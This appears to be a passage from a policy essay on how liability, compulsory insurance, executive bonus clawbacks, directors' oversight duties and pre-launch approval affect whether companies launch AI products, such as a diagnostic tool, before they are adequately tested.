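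Trout, who works for an AI insurer, examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, but insurance against disasters such as leaks from storage tanks seems to have made them more careful. Insurers also struggle when claims arrive decades later, as they did with asbestos, so they may also struggle with software whose errors could surface as cancers years afterwards.

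For frontier AI, Trout compares two kinds of compulsory insurance:

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Against what | A wide range of harms, mostly small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Own insurance subsidiary allowed | Yes | No |

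Under the weak version, Trout expects little to change, because insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from accidents, while the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Under the strong version, hardly any insurer would offer cover voluntarily, so governments would have to push AI developers to form a jointly owned insurer or make existing insurers pool the risk. The precedent is nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect plants and bases premiums partly on what they find.

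The strong version is more convincing, but it would lack the decades of operating records that nuclear engineers have. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year, or about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer with that much revenue could easily afford the premium, so it might not delay a launch unless the insurer could also refuse cover.

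Trout's figures on who could pay damages are out of date. In mid-2025 investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, so $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, would have equaled a third of its value. At its 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the same damages would equal 2%. The leading developers are now much better able to pay damages, except in a catastrophe too big for any insurer.

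Without a requirement to offer AI cover, insurers have been reducing it. According to Trout, brokers in late 2025 still expected ordinary policies to pay for most AI accidents seen so far, such as invented facts or copyright violations. But more insurers were adding AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An exclusion may make a rich company more careful, since it has to pay for accidents itself, but if the company is poor, the main effect is that victims go unpaid.

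### Rules aimed at managers

Lawmakers could also change managers' incentives directly. When the gain is $60 million and the company pays for a fifth of the harm, the manager waits only if the weight on today's share price falls from 30% to below about 5%. The table shows how this threshold depends on liability.

| Share of the harm the company pays | Weight below which the manager waits, $10 million gain | Weight below which the manager waits, $60 million gain |
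|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 78% | 37% |

Making executives hold their shares for longer is the most obvious way to lower the weight. Li's results suggest that the gain from AI talk disappears within a year, so an executive who couldn't sell for two years after a launch would get little from it. But a holding period doesn't remove the pressure on an executive who expects to be fired for moving too slowly. And if the company pays for less than 12.5% of the harm, no holding period helps, because launching early also serves shareholders' long-run interest.

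Recovering bonuses could have more effect than the sums involved suggest. A manager who owns 0.1% of the company gains the equivalent of only $15,900 from launching early, even in the $60 million case. If a serious failure cost that manager a $400,000 bonus, the 4% added chance of failure would mean an expected loss of $16,000, which cancels the gain. The SEC's current rule, adopted in 2022, requires listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay only after correcting errors in their accounts, so it wouldn't cover a fatal product failure if the accounts were correct. A company could write a broader policy itself.

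Directors have a legal duty to oversee the company's main risks, but courts seldom find that they have broken it. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders have to show bad faith, for example that the board made no attempt to monitor a critical risk or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2021, a judge found that Boeing's shareholders had alleged enough for their case over the 737 MAX to proceed, because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Directors who expect an insurer to pay have less to fear, though the case gave other boards a good reason to put safety on the agenda.

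Directors owe this duty to the company, not to patients or pedestrians. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the general duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible enough to cover AI adoption but rarely enforced. Where the law equates those interests with shareholders' profits, a board can approve a launch whose risks fall mostly on other people without breaching the duty. Liability changes what the duty requires by making the company pay for those people's losses.

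### Lost benefits and small companies

Liability can also make companies wait too long. Suppose that launching the diagnostic tool early would bring patients $50 million of benefit that the company can't charge for. That benefit and the $5 million of profit total $55 million, which exceeds the $40 million of expected harm, so the early launch is worthwhile. But the manager will wait, even with a $60 million share price gain, if the company has to pay for all the harm and collects none of the $50 million.

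This objection is serious when a company isn't paid for the lives its product saves. Cruise's managers made a similar argument about driverless cars. The objection is weaker when buyers pay for results, because the company's profit then reflects more of the benefit. It also doesn't excuse inadequate testing, because a company that wants credit for saving lives has to test its product well enough to know that it saves them.

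The evidence doesn't settle how much liability is too much. Trout cites research that found liability encouraged innovation at some levels and discouraged it at others, and other work that found it had little effect on product safety. This lack of effect is most plausible when customers can judge a product's safety for themselves, which hospitals and patients often can't do with AI.

Small companies reasonably complain about the cost, since a single lawsuit or insurance policy takes a larger part of their income. Yet liability also deters them least, because they have the least to lose, and an injury is just as harmful to a patient when a start-up causes it. The EU directive offers a sensible compromise. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company, but the injured person can still claim against either.

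### Liability or approval before launch

A regulator that must approve a product before launch can stop a hasty manager whatever the share price does. In the deploy-or-wait example, neither the $60 million gain nor the manager's 30% weight matters if launching early is illegal. Shavell argued that such regulation is most useful when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability is better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. High-stakes AI often meets all these conditions, which is a reason to use both regulation and liability.

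The value of approval depends on the tests it requires, and most AI medical devices in the US can get clearance without a trial. Approval also delays careful and careless companies alike, and a regulator can't foresee every way people will use a product. Liability still applies after launch, when hospitals start using the software for patients it was never tested on.

In the US, strict approval can take the place of liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law suits over a medical device. Nearly all AI devices receive a lighter clearance that generally doesn't block these suits, so their makers face less scrutiny before launch but are easier to sue afterwards.

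Europe's liability and safety rules were supposed to reinforce each other, because a victim who shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules doesn't have to prove the defect. But the EU has since adopted the proposed delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). For at least a year, people injured by AI will be able to use the new liability rules but won't be able to cite a breach of those duties. This matters most for products that no other law requires anyone to test.
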